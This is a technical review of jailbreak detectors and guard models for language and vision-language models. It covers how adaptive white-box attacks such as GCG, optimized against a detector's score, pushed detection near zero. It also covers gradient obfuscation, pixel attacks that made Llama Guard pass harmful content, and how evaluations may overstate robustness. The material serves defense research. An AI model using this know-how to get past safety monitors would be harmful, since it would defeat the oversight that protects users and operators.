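- HiddenDetect measures the refusal signal in layers 16 to 29.
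- SaP checks the hidden state at layer 20 against its learned boundaries.
- HSF applies a small neural classifier to the last layer.
- GradSafe compares the gradients that a request produces with those of known harmful requests.

The attackers started from GCG, a published method that adds a string of text to a harmful request and keeps changing the string until the model is likely to comply. In the adaptive version, they also optimized the string to lower the detector's score. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public collection, and the harmless prompts from Databricks Dolly 15K, a set of ordinary instructions written by people.

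The researchers set each detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms on the 200 calibration prompts, then tested the detectors on 1,000 other prompts, half harmless and half attacks. They tried different balances between getting an answer and evading detection, and reported the one with the highest attack success rate. Because they chose it without considering detection, a different balance might have produced more undetected successes against HSF and GradSafe, which still caught some of the attacks on Llama 2.

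| Model | Detector | Attack success | Detection rate | False alarms | Undetected success, as reported | Undetected success, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | HiddenDetect | 81% | 4% | 9% | 78% | 77–81% |
| Llama 2 | SaP | 62% | 0% | 6% | 62% | 62% |
| Llama 2 | HSF | 67% | 28% | 4% | 48% | 39–67% |
| Llama 2 | GradSafe | 57% | 12% | 3% | 50% | 45–57% |
| Vicuna | HiddenDetect | 90% | 0% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
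| Vicuna | SaP | 92% | 0% | 8% | 92% | 92% |
| Vicuna | HSF | 90% | 0% | 7% | 90% | 90% |
| Vicuna | GradSafe | 81% | 0% | 4% | 81% | 81% |

The last column does not appear in the paper; it follows from the published rates by a calculation explained below.

The detectors did much better against ordinary GCG attacks, which do not try to evade them. On Llama 2, at the same 5% setting, HiddenDetect caught 83% of these attacks, SaP 73%, GradSafe 71% and HSF 38%. HSF lost the least when the attackers adapted, but it had caught few attacks to begin with. The weakness is not specific to hidden-state detectors, because GradSafe does not read hidden states and its detection rate still fell to 12% on Llama 2 and 0% on Vicuna.

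In six of the eight tests, the detector flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the attacks. HiddenDetect on Llama 2, for example, flagged about 45 of the 500 harmless prompts and 20 of the 500 attacks, so most of its alarms were false. If the attacks had merely resembled ordinary prompts, it would have flagged the two groups equally often.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' appendix shows that HiddenDetect failed while monitoring layers 16 to 29, the range Jiang and colleagues chose for LLaVA-1.6. This contradicts their explanation that it failed because it monitors a single layer, which lets an attacker hide harmful behaviour in the others. Since monitoring 14 of the model's 32 layers did not protect it, adding a few more to the same score seems unlikely to help much.

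The type of score may matter more than the number of layers. HiddenDetect's score rises when the model leans towards refusing. An attacker who wants an answer already tries to reduce that leaning, so getting an answer and lowering the score may reinforce each other. The Llama 2 results fit this explanation, since attacks on HiddenDetect drew harmful answers 81% of the time, compared with 57% to 67% for attacks on the other three detectors. The Vicuna results don't fit it, since the attack on SaP succeeded slightly more often than the one on HiddenDetect. The experiment was not designed to separate the effect of score type from that of the number of layers.

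### What the joint rate could be

The reported undetected success rates are products that assume independence, such as 0.81 × (1 − 0.04) = 0.78 for HiddenDetect on Llama 2. The two published rates limit the true figure even without that assumption. If s is the attack success rate and d is the detection rate, then:

s − d ≤ undetected success rate ≤ the smaller of s and 1 − d

If d is larger than s, the lower limit is zero.

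About 405 of the 500 attacks against HiddenDetect drew harmful answers, and the detector flagged about 20 of the 500. If all 20 flagged attacks succeeded, 385 successes went undetected, or 77% of all attacks. If all 20 were among the 95 failures, all 405 successes went undetected, or 81%. The true figure lies between the two, so the assumption of independence makes almost no difference to the finding.

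The assumption matters more when a detector catches more attacks. On Llama 2, HSF flagged about 140 attacks, and about 335 attacks drew harmful answers. Depending on how many attacks were in both groups, between 195 and 335 succeeded undetected, or 39% to 67%, compared with a reported 48%. This uncertainty disappears when a detector flags nothing, as with SaP on Llama 2 and all four detectors on Vicuna, because every success is then undetected. Averaged over the four detectors, the rate of undetected success is between 56% and 67% on Llama 2, compared with a reported 60%, and 88% on Vicuna.

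The paper does not specify whether the detection rate covers all 500 attacks or only the successful ones. If it covers only the successful ones, the product is already the exact joint rate and the ranges are unnecessary. The results for MTK, the group's own detector, suggest that it covers all 500. Several MTK runs had a 0% attack success rate and a 100% reported detection rate, and a detection rate for successful attacks alone would have been undefined in those runs. The ranges are therefore the safer reading, but HiddenDetect's undetected success rate on Llama 2 is at least 77% either way.

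A potentially larger measurement problem is that the paper's description of its metrics omits who or what judged answers to be harmful. GCG makes the model likely to open with a phrase such as "Sure, here is how to", but the model can then write nothing useful. A judge that counted such answers as harmful would inflate every attack success rate in the table, along with the undetected success rates. It would not affect the detection rates, which are low enough on their own to show that the attackers learned to evade the detectors.

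### Whether adjusting the detector helps

Lowering the detector's threshold could catch more of these attacks, but the flagged shares suggest that it would also flag large numbers of harmless requests, and the 5% false-alarm rate is already high for a service with many users. Raising the threshold reduces detection even when attackers don't adapt. In the same group's tests on ordinary GCG attacks, HiddenDetect caught 83% at a 5% false-alarm rate, 52% at 1% and 3% at 0.1%. A higher threshold also makes evasion easier for an adaptive attacker, because the score doesn't have to fall as far.

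More training data can also make a detector worse at catching attacks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues added harmless prompts with alarming words to each detector's training examples, hoping to reduce false alarms. SaP's false-alarm rate on such prompts fell from 3% to 1%, but its detection of ordinary GCG attacks fell from 73% to 41%. HSF's detection rate fell from 38% to 23%, while HiddenDetect's fell by only three points. The researchers conclude that changing the threshold cannot fix both missed attacks and false alarms in such detectors. The experiment supports this for SaP and HSF, but HiddenDetect's small loss suggests that its problem is mainly with adaptive attackers.

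A defender can also collect the attacks that got through and train the detector to recognise them. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, retrained a monitor on past evasions for more than 70 rounds, and the attacker could still find new ones. HiddenDetect has no classifier to retrain. Its operator could instead change the word list or the range of layers, but an attacker who learned of the change could run the search again.

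### Objections to the test

Few real attackers know as much as the attackers in this experiment. A company that keeps its model's weights private can also keep its detector private, and an attacker who can only send requests can't compute gradients to guide the attack.

Full access is a more realistic assumption for the many services that run open models, at least when they use HiddenDetect. SaP and HSF are harder to copy from the model's weights because each has parts that its operator trained. An attacker without those parts could train a similar detector and hope that whatever evades the copy also evades the original. The experiment did not test this, because its attackers always had the deployed detector. This would be a useful next test, since keeping trained parts secret is one of the few advantages an operator of an open model has.

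Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also proposed a competing detector, MTK, which tracks how a request's position relative to known harmless and harmful examples changes from layer to layer. In their tests, MTK kept the rate of successful, undetected attacks below 20% on both models. They had an incentive to attack the older detectors harder than their own, but this casts more doubt on MTK's good result than on the older detectors' bad ones. MTK may have done well because the attack on it was weak, whereas the prompts that evaded the older detectors exist regardless of the researchers' motives.

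The group could still have biased the older detectors' results by setting those detectors up badly. The layer range used for HiddenDetect is reasonable for Vicuna, which is closely related to the language model in LLaVA-1.6, but less obviously right for Llama 2. HiddenDetect still caught 83% of ordinary GCG attacks on Llama 2, so it was working before the attackers adapted. HSF caught only 38%, and its developers might reasonably object that another configuration would have done better.

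Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) found that an informed attacker could evade JBShield, a different hidden-state detector, on the text-only model Llama 3 8B, although they too were proposing a replacement. Chen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SaP, acknowledge that white-box attackers can defeat fixed detectors. They don't claim that their own detector can withstand such attackers, so their admission is hard to explain as an attempt to promote a rival product.

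At least one group reports that its detector withstood an informed attacker. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) describes a text detector that caught 84.3% of white-box adaptive attacks, while the attack success rate fell to 7%. When attackers evaded it, their changes often destroyed the meaning of the request, so the model had nothing harmful to answer. But these attackers put evasion ahead of getting an answer, which would lower the success rate against any detector. A fairer test would try several weightings of the two aims and report the one with the most undetected successes.

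These experiments used Llama 2 and Vicuna, which take only text, so the table above cannot show whether an attacker who adjusts pixels would find evasion easier.

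## The case for watching how signals change across layers and modalities

Some researchers accept that an informed attacker can lower a fixed refusal score, and argue that a detector should measure relations instead. It could track how a request's position among known examples changes from layer to layer, or check whether the model's reaction to a picture and a text together fits its reactions to each alone. An attacker would then have to keep many quantities consistent while still getting the harmful answer. MTK, the detector that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues proposed after defeating four others, follows requests across layers. FlowGuard, which Yeon and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, compares the image with the text. Both groups attacked their own detectors and report that the detectors held up.

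### Ranking neighbours at every layer

MTK compares each request with a bank of stored examples. For text models, the bank holds 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. None is a jailbreak, and 200 of the harmless ones only look harmful. The software records the hidden state of each example's last token at every layer. When a request arrives, MTK does the following at each layer:

1. It measures the distance from the request's hidden state to each of the 1,600 stored ones.
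2. It sorts the examples from nearest to farthest.
3. It finds the ten nearest harmless examples and averages their positions in the sorted list.

If the ten nearest examples are all harmless, the average rank is 5.5, the lowest possible value. If 100 harmful examples are closer than any harmless one, the average is at least 105.5. The average depends only on the order of the examples, so doubling every distance in a layer would not change it.

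A model with 32 layers produces a sequence of 32 averages. MTK uses an isolation forest, a large set of random decision trees, to judge whether a sequence is unusual. Each tree keeps splitting the data at random values, and a point unlike the rest tends to end up alone after only a few splits. MTK trains the forest only on harmless sequences, and the operator sets the threshold from the scores of harmless prompts.

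Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that harmless prompts stay close to harmless examples throughout the model, while the position of jailbreaks shifts between layers. In their plots of one automated attack, the prompts lay closer to the harmful examples at around layers 16 to 20 and drifted towards the harmless ones after about layer 22. This resembles the refusal signal that HiddenDetect measures, which also peaks in the middle layers and then fades. MTK may therefore pick up much of the same signal, but it uses the rise and fall as evidence instead of adding up the signal's strength across layers. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes another detector that follows hidden states, but it does so while the model writes the answer.

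Against ten ordinary text attacks, MTK had an average AUROC between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four models, compared with 0.58 to 0.90 for HiddenDetect. The gap was smaller on typed and generated images, where MTK averaged 0.940 on LLaVA-1.6 and 0.924 on Qwen-VL, slightly ahead of HiddenDetect on both. MTK's clearest advantage on images was fewer false alarms. When tested on harmless image requests that look harmful, it flagged 1.4% with LLaVA and 7.3% with Qwen-VL, both lower than HiddenDetect's rates. However, 50 of the 300 harmless examples in its image bank came from USB, the benchmark that also supplied those test requests.

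MTK also detects fewer attacks at stricter thresholds. It caught 93% of ordinary GCG attacks on text at a 5% false-alarm rate, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

### Attackers who knew MTK

MTK's attackers had full access to the model and the detector, as did those who defeated HiddenDetect. The attackers could not optimise MTK's score because its sorting step leaves no usable gradient, so they optimised three substitutes based on how close a prompt's hidden states were to those of the stored examples.

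The group's main comparison uses the substitute that it considers the closest imitation of MTK. The attack using this substitute produced the Llama 2 result discussed earlier, in which MTK caught 76% of attempts and the reported undetected success rate was 17%, with a possible range of 0% to 24%. On Vicuna, the attack drew harmful answers 88% of the time and MTK caught 85% of attempts. The reported undetected success rate was 13%, with a possible range of 3% to 15%. Even the upper ends of these ranges are far below the 77% or more that attackers achieved against HiddenDetect on Llama 2.

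The group also ran each substitute on Llama 2 with nine different weights on evasion, 27 runs in all. The table includes seven of these runs to show the range of outcomes. The main comparison uses substitute C, and the last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Substitute | Weight on evasion | Attack success | Detection rate | Undetected success, as reported | Undetected success, possible range |
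|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lowest | 62% | 80% | 12% | 0–20% |
| A | Second highest | 38% | 52% | 18% | 0–38% |
| A | Highest | 21% | 29% | 15% | 0–21% |
| B | Lowest | 75% | 75% | 19% | 0–25% |
| B | Highest | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| C | Lowest | 72% | 76% | 17% | 0–24% |
| C | Highest | 57% | 76% | 14% | 0–24% |

The highest reported rate of undetected success is 19%, but the true worst case could be twice that. In one run, 38% of attempts succeeded and MTK caught 52%. The attempts it caught may all have been ones the model refused, in which case every success went undetected.

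Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also cite an average detection rate of 85% across the sweep. In seven of the 27 runs, all with substitute B, at most 5% of attempts drew harmful answers, and MTK detected every attempt. Operators gain little from detecting attacks that fail anyway, and without those runs the average is 80%.

Each run may also contain far fewer than the 500 jailbreak prompts per attack given in the appendix. Of the 19 detection rates in the sweep that are below 100%, 16 are multiples of 1/21, rounded to two decimals: 0.76 is 16/21, 0.81 is 17/21 and 0.95 is 20/21. Only about a fifth of all two-decimal values fit that pattern, so 16 matches would be very unlikely with 500 prompts. The most likely explanation is that each run had about 21 prompts, though this is inferred from the rounded rates. If so, MTK caught 16 of 21 attacks in the main Llama 2 result, and a 95% confidence interval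 for its detection rate runs from about 53% to 92%.

The attack success rates for the four older detectors on Llama 2 are also multiples of 1/21, so those tests may have been small as well. The small sample matters less for those results. SaP caught none of the attacks on it, which is a clear failure even with 21 prompts, while a rate of 76% on 21 prompts could come from a mediocre detector or a good one.

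Taking the worst single run also understates what an attacker with a copy of the detector could do, because they could privately test every version on the same request and submit only a prompt that passes. If the 27 runs were independent, at least one would succeed undetected for about 90% of requests at the reported rates. Runs on the same request are probably correlated, which would lower that figure. Counting the undetected successes for each request would have given the actual percentage.

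MTK's bank and its adaptive tests share some data sources. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that the bank and tests draw on different datasets, but the adaptive tests took harmless prompts from Dolly and harmful requests from AdvBench, which both also supplied examples for the bank. The effect is probably modest. In ordinary tests on Llama 2, a bank with harmful examples from SafeRLHF did slightly better than one with AdvBench examples (AUROC 0.905 against 0.883, with the same source of harmless prompts).

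### Comparing the picture, the text and both together

FlowGuard reads only the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer, so it is not a hidden-state detector in the strict sense. Call the probabilities P_text when the model gets the text alone, P_image when it gets the image with the neutral prompt "Describe this image", and P_both when it gets the actual request. FlowGuard reduces them to four numbers:

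visual uniqueness = KL(P_both ‖ P_text)

textual uniqueness = KL(P_both ‖ P_image)

redundancy = 1 − JSD(P_text ‖ P_image)

synergy = (H(P_text) + H(P_image)) / 2 − H(P_both)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely words give 2 bits, and one certain word gives 0. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the second set of probabilities predicts words drawn from the first, and is 0 when the two are identical. Visual uniqueness is therefore large when adding the image changes the model's prediction a lot. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric measure based on KL that ranges from 0 to 1, so redundancy is high when the text alone and the image alone lead to similar predictions. Synergy is positive when the model is more certain given both the text and the image than it is, on average, given only one of them.

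An invented case with four possible first words shows what the numbers capture:

| | Harmless request | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| P_text | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ½, ¼, ⅛, ⅛ |
| P_image | ½, ¼, ⅛, ⅛ | ½, ¼, ⅛, ⅛ |
| P_both | ½, ½, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| Visual uniqueness | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Textual uniqueness | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Redundancy | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Synergy | 0.88 | −0.25 |

In the attack, the text and image separately lead to identical predictions, so the attack looks more consistent than the harmless request when measured by redundancy. Synergy reveals the attack because combining the two leaves the model less certain. Yeon and colleagues found the same contrast in their ablations, where synergy alone had an AUROC above 0.88 on each set of attacks, while redundancy alone had a worse-than-guessing AUROC of about 0.32 on a benchmark of harmful combinations.

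Like MTK, FlowGuard passes its numbers to an isolation forest trained only on harmless examples. FlowGuard's training set was 10,000 ordinary image-question pairs. It averaged an AUROC of 0.942 on attacks that did not try to evade it, and it let through fewer successful image attacks than the guard model Llama Guard 4 in most of the group's tests.

One fixed threshold setting gave 5.2% false alarms and let 9.5% of attacks succeed, while the default gave 2.4% and 8.2%. Moving the threshold on a single score cannot improve both rates at once, so the results must come from different trained forests or different samples. Differences of a point or two between settings therefore mean little.

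There is a good argument that FlowGuard's features are hard to fake, because an attacker who changes only the image cannot change how the model reacts to the text alone. If the text is a forbidden request, the model leans towards refusing it, so an image that makes the model comply has to move the combined prediction away from the text-only one. Visual uniqueness measures the size of that shift. The argument is weaker when the text is harmless, as in attacks that type the request into the image. It also assumes that compliance shows in the first word, but a harmful answer can begin with a neutral word such as "The".

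### FlowGuard's adaptive tests

In an appendix, Yeon and colleagues describe two tests on VLMs. In one, the attacker had the VLM's gradients and full knowledge of FlowGuard, and tried to get a harmful answer while keeping the four features close to their average on harmless inputs. That average stood in for the isolation forest, which has no gradients. Yeon and colleagues report results for four settings of how heavily the attack weighted evasion. By default, FlowGuard flags anomaly scores above 0.5.

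| Weight on evasion | Attack success, without blocking | Anomaly score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.962 |
| Low | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.918 |
| Medium | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.781 |
| High | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.518 |

The group concludes that attackers cannot both succeed and stay hidden, since no setting combined a success rate above 50% with a score below 0.5. It adds that AUROC stays at 0.78 or higher until the attack collapses.

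An AUROC of 0.781 is compatible with weak detection at a low false-alarm rate. Every flagged attack scores higher than every unflagged harmless request, so the AUROC is at least d × (1 − f), where d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. At FlowGuard's reported false-alarm rate of 2.4%, d can be at most 0.781 / 0.976, or 80%, so FlowGuard missed at least a fifth of the medium-weight attacks. If the scores of attacks and harmless requests formed two bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 19%, though the attacks' anomaly score of 0.61, above the threshold, suggests that it did better. The paper does not report how many attacks succeeded undetected in this test, and the published figures are consistent with any rate from 0% to 42% at the medium weight.

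Labelling the high-weight row a failed attack is too generous to the detector, because its AUROC there, 0.518, is close to guessing. If FlowGuard missed nearly all of these attempts, an attacker with 20 independent tries would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one undetected harmful answer. Attack success fell from 42% at the medium weight to 7% at the high weight, but the test skips the weights in between, where an attacker would look for the best compromise between success and evasion.

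The attack was probably weaker than it needed to be because it aimed at the harmless average. The isolation forest accepts a whole region of harmless-looking values, and harmless requests vary widely within it. An attacker only has to reach the edge of that region, so pulling every attack towards the middle sacrifices success for more stealth than evasion requires.

Yeon and colleagues state that the trade-off held for text, image and combined attacks, but they publish only one set of figures, so it is unclear how strong the evidence is for image attacks alone.

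The other test checked whether an attacker could fool FlowGuard by making the text and the image both push the model towards the same compliant opening. The group took 200 harmful requests, optimised a text addition and an image separately for each, and combined them. The combined inputs drew harmful answers 86.4% of the time on an undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11.2% of the time with FlowGuard running. As in the group's other tests, the 11.2% counts only attacks that drew a harmful answer without being detected. The average synergy was −0.31 for the attacks and +0.42 for matched harmless inputs, so agreement on the most likely word did not extend to the rest of the probabilities.

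This is useful evidence against one plausible weakness, but the attackers never optimised for a lower FlowGuard score. They also fitted each half with the other unmodified, so the procedure did not push the combined prediction towards looking normal.

### Detectors without usable gradients

Both detectors contain a step that has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. Suppose the nearest harmful example is at distance 3.0 from a request and the nearest harmless one is at 3.2, so the harmless example ranks second. If a small change to the request brings the harmless example to 3.1, its rank stays the same, but at 2.9 it jumps to first. The gradient is zero between jumps and undefined at them. Isolation forests behave the same way because their trees compare numbers with fixed cut-offs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls such gradients shattered and lists them among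 the ways a defence can hide its weaknesses from an attack.

Hiding the direction an attacker should follow does not remove a detector's weak spot. When a substitute attack fails, either no evading input exists or the substitute pointed the wrong way, and the failure does not show which. FlowGuard's four features are smooth, so its attacker needed a substitute only for the final forest, while MTK's attackers needed one for both the ranking and the forest.

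If a substitute tracks the real detector, putting more weight on evasion should lower the detection rate. In FlowGuard's published results, AUROC fell steadily from 0.962 to 0.518 as the weight rose, so the test shows that evading FlowGuard is possible, though difficult for this attacker. MTK's substitutes mostly fail this check. As the weight rose, detection increased from 75% to 100% with substitute B, and with substitute C it varied between 71% and 95% with no trend. Only substitute A eventually lowered detection, to 29% at the highest weight. Much of MTK's apparent robustness may therefore come from attacks that did not effectively target the detector.

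The comparison with older detectors is also uneven. Attackers optimised directly against the scores of HiddenDetect, SaP and HSF, which are smooth enough to allow this, but they optimised only against stand-ins for MTK's score.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine image-classifier defences from a single conference that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on misleading gradients. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. No single attack strategy worked against all thirteen, which is a reason to doubt that testing against a few standard attacks can establish robustness.

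*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposed an older defence that closely resembles MTK. It finds an image's nearest training examples at every layer of a classifier and treats the answer as unreliable when those neighbours disagree. The paper tested an adaptive attacker, which did poorly. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) repeated that attack on handwritten digits, and accuracy stayed at 89%. When their attack replaced the all-or-nothing neighbour count with a smooth approximation across all layers, accuracy fell to 17% under the same limit on pixel changes. *AdvKnn* (2019) described another way to estimate gradients for nearest-neighbour methods.

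These results do not show that MTK would fail in the same way. Sitawarin and Wagner only had to make a small network misread a digit, while MTK's attackers must get a large model to write a harmful answer. MTK's attackers also had to choose words, which are harder to optimise than the pixels Sitawarin and Wagner adjusted. The results are still relevant to MTK because the defence had withstood its designers' substitute and then failed against a better one.

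Detectors that rank neighbours across layers have also faced adaptive attacks in research on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants by poisoning a model's training data. In *TED-LaST*, Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that two adaptive attacks got around TED, which ranks each input against examples of its predicted class at every layer, and they respond by giving some layers more weight than others. *TED++* (2025) attributes the weakness partly to high-dimensional spaces, where the nearest and farthest examples can be almost equally far away, so unusual inputs pass for neighbours. Jailbreakers cannot influence training as backdoor attackers can, but the problem with distances could affect MTK too.

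### What would be stronger evidence

A test of MTK should first check whether the attack can evade the detector when it does not also have to produce a harmful answer. If it cannot, the substitute is probably poor, and testers will learn little about the detector from the combined test. Testers can also drop substitutes and use a search that tries changes and keeps those that lower the detector's real score. This search is slow but does not need gradients. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes the warning sign to look for, which is that attacks without gradients succeed where attacks with gradients fail.

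Passing that comparison would not settle the matter. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a defence can depend on misleading gradients without showing any of the five usual signs of them. Attacks by people with no stake in the detector would be stronger evidence. So would tests that use a few hundred prompts per setting and count the attempts that both jailbreak the model and evade the detector at a false-alarm rate of 1% or lower.

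The largest gap in MTK's evaluation is on images, because its adaptive attackers used only text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a jailbreak's hidden states among those of harmless prompts at every layer and still get a harmful answer.

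## The case for a separate guard model

An attacker who adjusts a VLM's hidden states gains nothing against a filter that does not read them. A guard model has its own weights, so an image that makes the VLM comply does not necessarily change the guard's classification, and the attacker has to fool both models. Published tests support this argument for ordinary attacks, but there is much less evidence about attackers who also target the guard.

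### How a guard classifies a conversation

Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, describe a guard that Meta built for conversations about images. Meta has since released a newer version, but the design is still a good illustration. The guard's input has four parts:

- a numbered list of harms, with a description of each
- an instruction to classify either the user's request or the model's answer
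- the conversation, including the image
- the required output format

The guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the numbers of the categories that the content violates. The 13 categories, which include violent crime, self-harm, privacy and indiscriminate weapons, come from the industry consortium MLCommons.

Meta built the guard by fine-tuning its 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision model on 22,500 labelled requests and 40,034 labelled answers. It jailbroke its own models to get enough harmful answers. During training, it shuffled the category numbers and randomly left out categories that an example did not violate, so the guard had to use the list it was given instead of memorising a fixed one. An operator should therefore be able to drop a category that doesn't suit a service, such as specialised medical advice.

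Later guards extend this basic design. *OmniGuard* (2025) also covers video and audio, and adds a written explanation of each decision. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained *ProGuard* on 87,000 labelled samples to recognise and describe harms missing from its list.

Answers are easier to classify than requests. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user who uploads a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this". Whether the request is harmful depends on which object the user means, but the answer will usually make that clear. On Meta's internal test, the guard caught 62% of harmful requests with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, and 92% of harmful answers with a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. HiddenDetect and the other detectors that read the last input token can use only the request.

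### Why two models should be harder to fool

An attacker who has a VLM's weights can often rebuild its hidden-state detector too. With a separate guard, a pixel change that lowers the guard's score may not make the VLM more likely to comply.

How much a separate guard model helps depends on how different it is from the model it protects. If an operator used Llama Guard 3 Vision to protect Llama 3.2 Vision, the model it came from, an image that misleads one might well mislead the other, because both started from the same weights.

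Checking the answer adds a different obstacle for the attacker, because the guard reads the harmful text itself and the image is only context. If the guard reads only the answer, the image can't influence it directly, and the attacker's remaining option is to make the VLM disguise the answer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks of this kind on Anthropic's earlier text guards. Some disguised answers made no sense without the request, so a classifier that saw only the output missed them. The disguise also made the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the output reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

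Anthropic's remedy was to classify each answer together with its request. In a VLM, the guard would then also receive the image, so an attacker who can adjust pixels could influence it again. An operator could run one check on the answer alone and another on the whole conversation, but this would require a third model call.

### Llama Guard 4 against a hidden-state baseline

Yeon and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, Meta's newer guard with 12 billion parameters, alongside FlowGuard on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They also built a simple hidden-state baseline, an isolation forest trained only on harmless requests that flags outliers among the VLM's final-layer hidden states. The table shows attack success on MM-SafetyBench, counting only undetected successes when the model is defended.

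| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 4 | Hidden-state baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 38.2% | 6.2% | 24.5% |
| FigStep (request typed into the image) | 84.0% | 4.1% | 39.4% |
| VAJM (image optimised against the VLM) | 51.0% | 11.5% | 32.5% |
| UMK (image and text optimised together) | 96.0% | 11.5% | 52.8% |
| CBSC (forbidden words in a colour code) | 94.8% | 20.2% | 51.6% |

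Llama Guard 4 blocked about 77% of the VAJM attacks that succeeded without a defense, 88% for UMK and 79% for CBSC. The baseline blocked 36%, 45% and 46%.

VAJM, the attack by Qi's group, pairs an optimised image with a harmful instruction. The guard can often recognise the instruction from the text, whatever effect the image has on the VLM. CBSC hides the forbidden words, so the guard has to combine the image and the text to find them, which may be why it did worse on CBSC.

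The guard's lead was smaller on VLSU, a benchmark of requests in which the harm comes from combining an innocent-looking picture with innocent-looking text. With Llama Guard 4, the attack success rate was 19.5% for VAJM and 28.4% for UMK, compared with 32.7% and 52.9% for the baseline. The baseline's rates were almost the same as on MM-SafetyBench.

Unlike HiddenDetect, the baseline reads the final layer, where Jiang and colleagues found that the refusal signal had faded, and it uses neither refusal words nor harmful examples. It also blocked many ordinary requests, cutting LLaVA's accuracy on everyday image questions from 79.4% to 68.4%. The filter therefore stopped roughly one in seven of the questions that the model would have answered correctly. A looser threshold would reduce these false alarms but let even more attacks through. Llama Guard 4 beat this poor hidden-state detector, but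 the comparison doesn't show how it would do against a good one.

None of the attacks in the table targeted the defence. VAJM and UMK optimised their images against the VLM alone, and the paper's only adaptive attacks were on FlowGuard. Yeon and colleagues also used Llama Guard 4 to check only the image and the request, not the answer. Checking the answer too might bring the attack success rate below 11.5%, but an attacker who knew about the guard might raise it well above that in the setup they tested.

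ECSO was the one other defence in the test that looked at answers. It asks the VLM whether the beginning of its own answer is harmful, and if so replaces the image with a caption and has the model answer again. It reduced the success rate of VAJM to 6.7% and CBSC to 13.9%, both lower than with Llama Guard 4, and UMK to 12.4%. It barely affected text attacks, one of which still succeeded 57.1% of the time, compared with 58.4% without a defence. Part of ECSO's success against image attacks must come from removing the image, so these results don't isolate the value of checking answers.

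### What the study that defeated HiddenDetect left out

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues list four defences that use a language model as a judge, including the original Llama Guard, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and SelfDefend, which uses a GPT model. They mark all four as not applicable under adaptive attacks, saying such attacks "are not directly comparable". That is reasonable in a study of detectors that read internal signals, but it means the experiment in which HiddenDetect's detection rate fell to 4% or less provides no evidence that a guard would have held up better.

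The group did test SelfDefend against attacks that made no attempt to evade it, all of them text-only. Its average AUROC over ten attacks was nearly the same whichever model it protected:

| Protected model | SelfDefend | HiddenDetect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.848 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3 | 0.837 | 0.584 |
| Mistral | 0.848 | 0.789 |
| Vicuna | 0.855 | 0.895 |

This stability is expected because a separate guard never reads the protected model's internals. SelfDefend's AUROC on harmful requests translated into Zulu was 0.876 for all four models. HiddenDetect's AUROC on another attack, SAA, ranged from 0.088 on Llama 3, far worse than guessing, to 0.799 on Vicuna. An operator who replaces the protected model can expect a guard's test results to carry over, but has to retest a hidden-state detector.

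SelfDefend's performance varied by attack, from about 0.62 to 0.95. Its biggest weakness was false alarms. At a threshold that flagged 4% of ordinary harmless prompts, it flagged 55% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while HiddenDetect flagged 6% of these. Adding harmless look-alikes to SelfDefend's examples reduced SelfDefend's false-alarm rate on such prompts to 26%, while its detection of ordinary GCG attacks stayed at 99%. This was a better trade-off than the same change produced for SaP, but an operator would still be blocking a quarter of legitimate questions on sensitive topics.

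In their image tests, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues included HiddenDetect but no guard like Llama Guard, while Yeon and colleagues tested a guard but not HiddenDetect. Both studies tested ECSO, which allows a rough comparison. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found an average AUROC on LLaVA of 0.928 for HiddenDetect and 0.825 for ECSO. Yeon and colleagues found that ECSO was about as good as Llama Guard 4 against many of the image attacks. This is weak evidence that HiddenDetect could compete with a guard when nobody is trying to evade it, but the studies used different attacks, metrics and versions of LLaVA.

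### Attacks aimed at the guard

Meta publishes the weights of Llama Guard 3 Vision, so Chi and colleagues assumed that attackers would have them. In the image test, they adjusted the pixels of each image in 100 harmful conversations to make the guard output "safe". In a separate test, they used GCG to add a string of text to each of 100 text-only conversations. The table gives the share of harmful items that the guard passed as safe.

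| What the attacker changed | What the guard checked | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, each pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range | Request | 21% | 70% |
| Image, without limit | Request | 21% | 82% |
| Image, each pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range | Answer | 6% | 22% |
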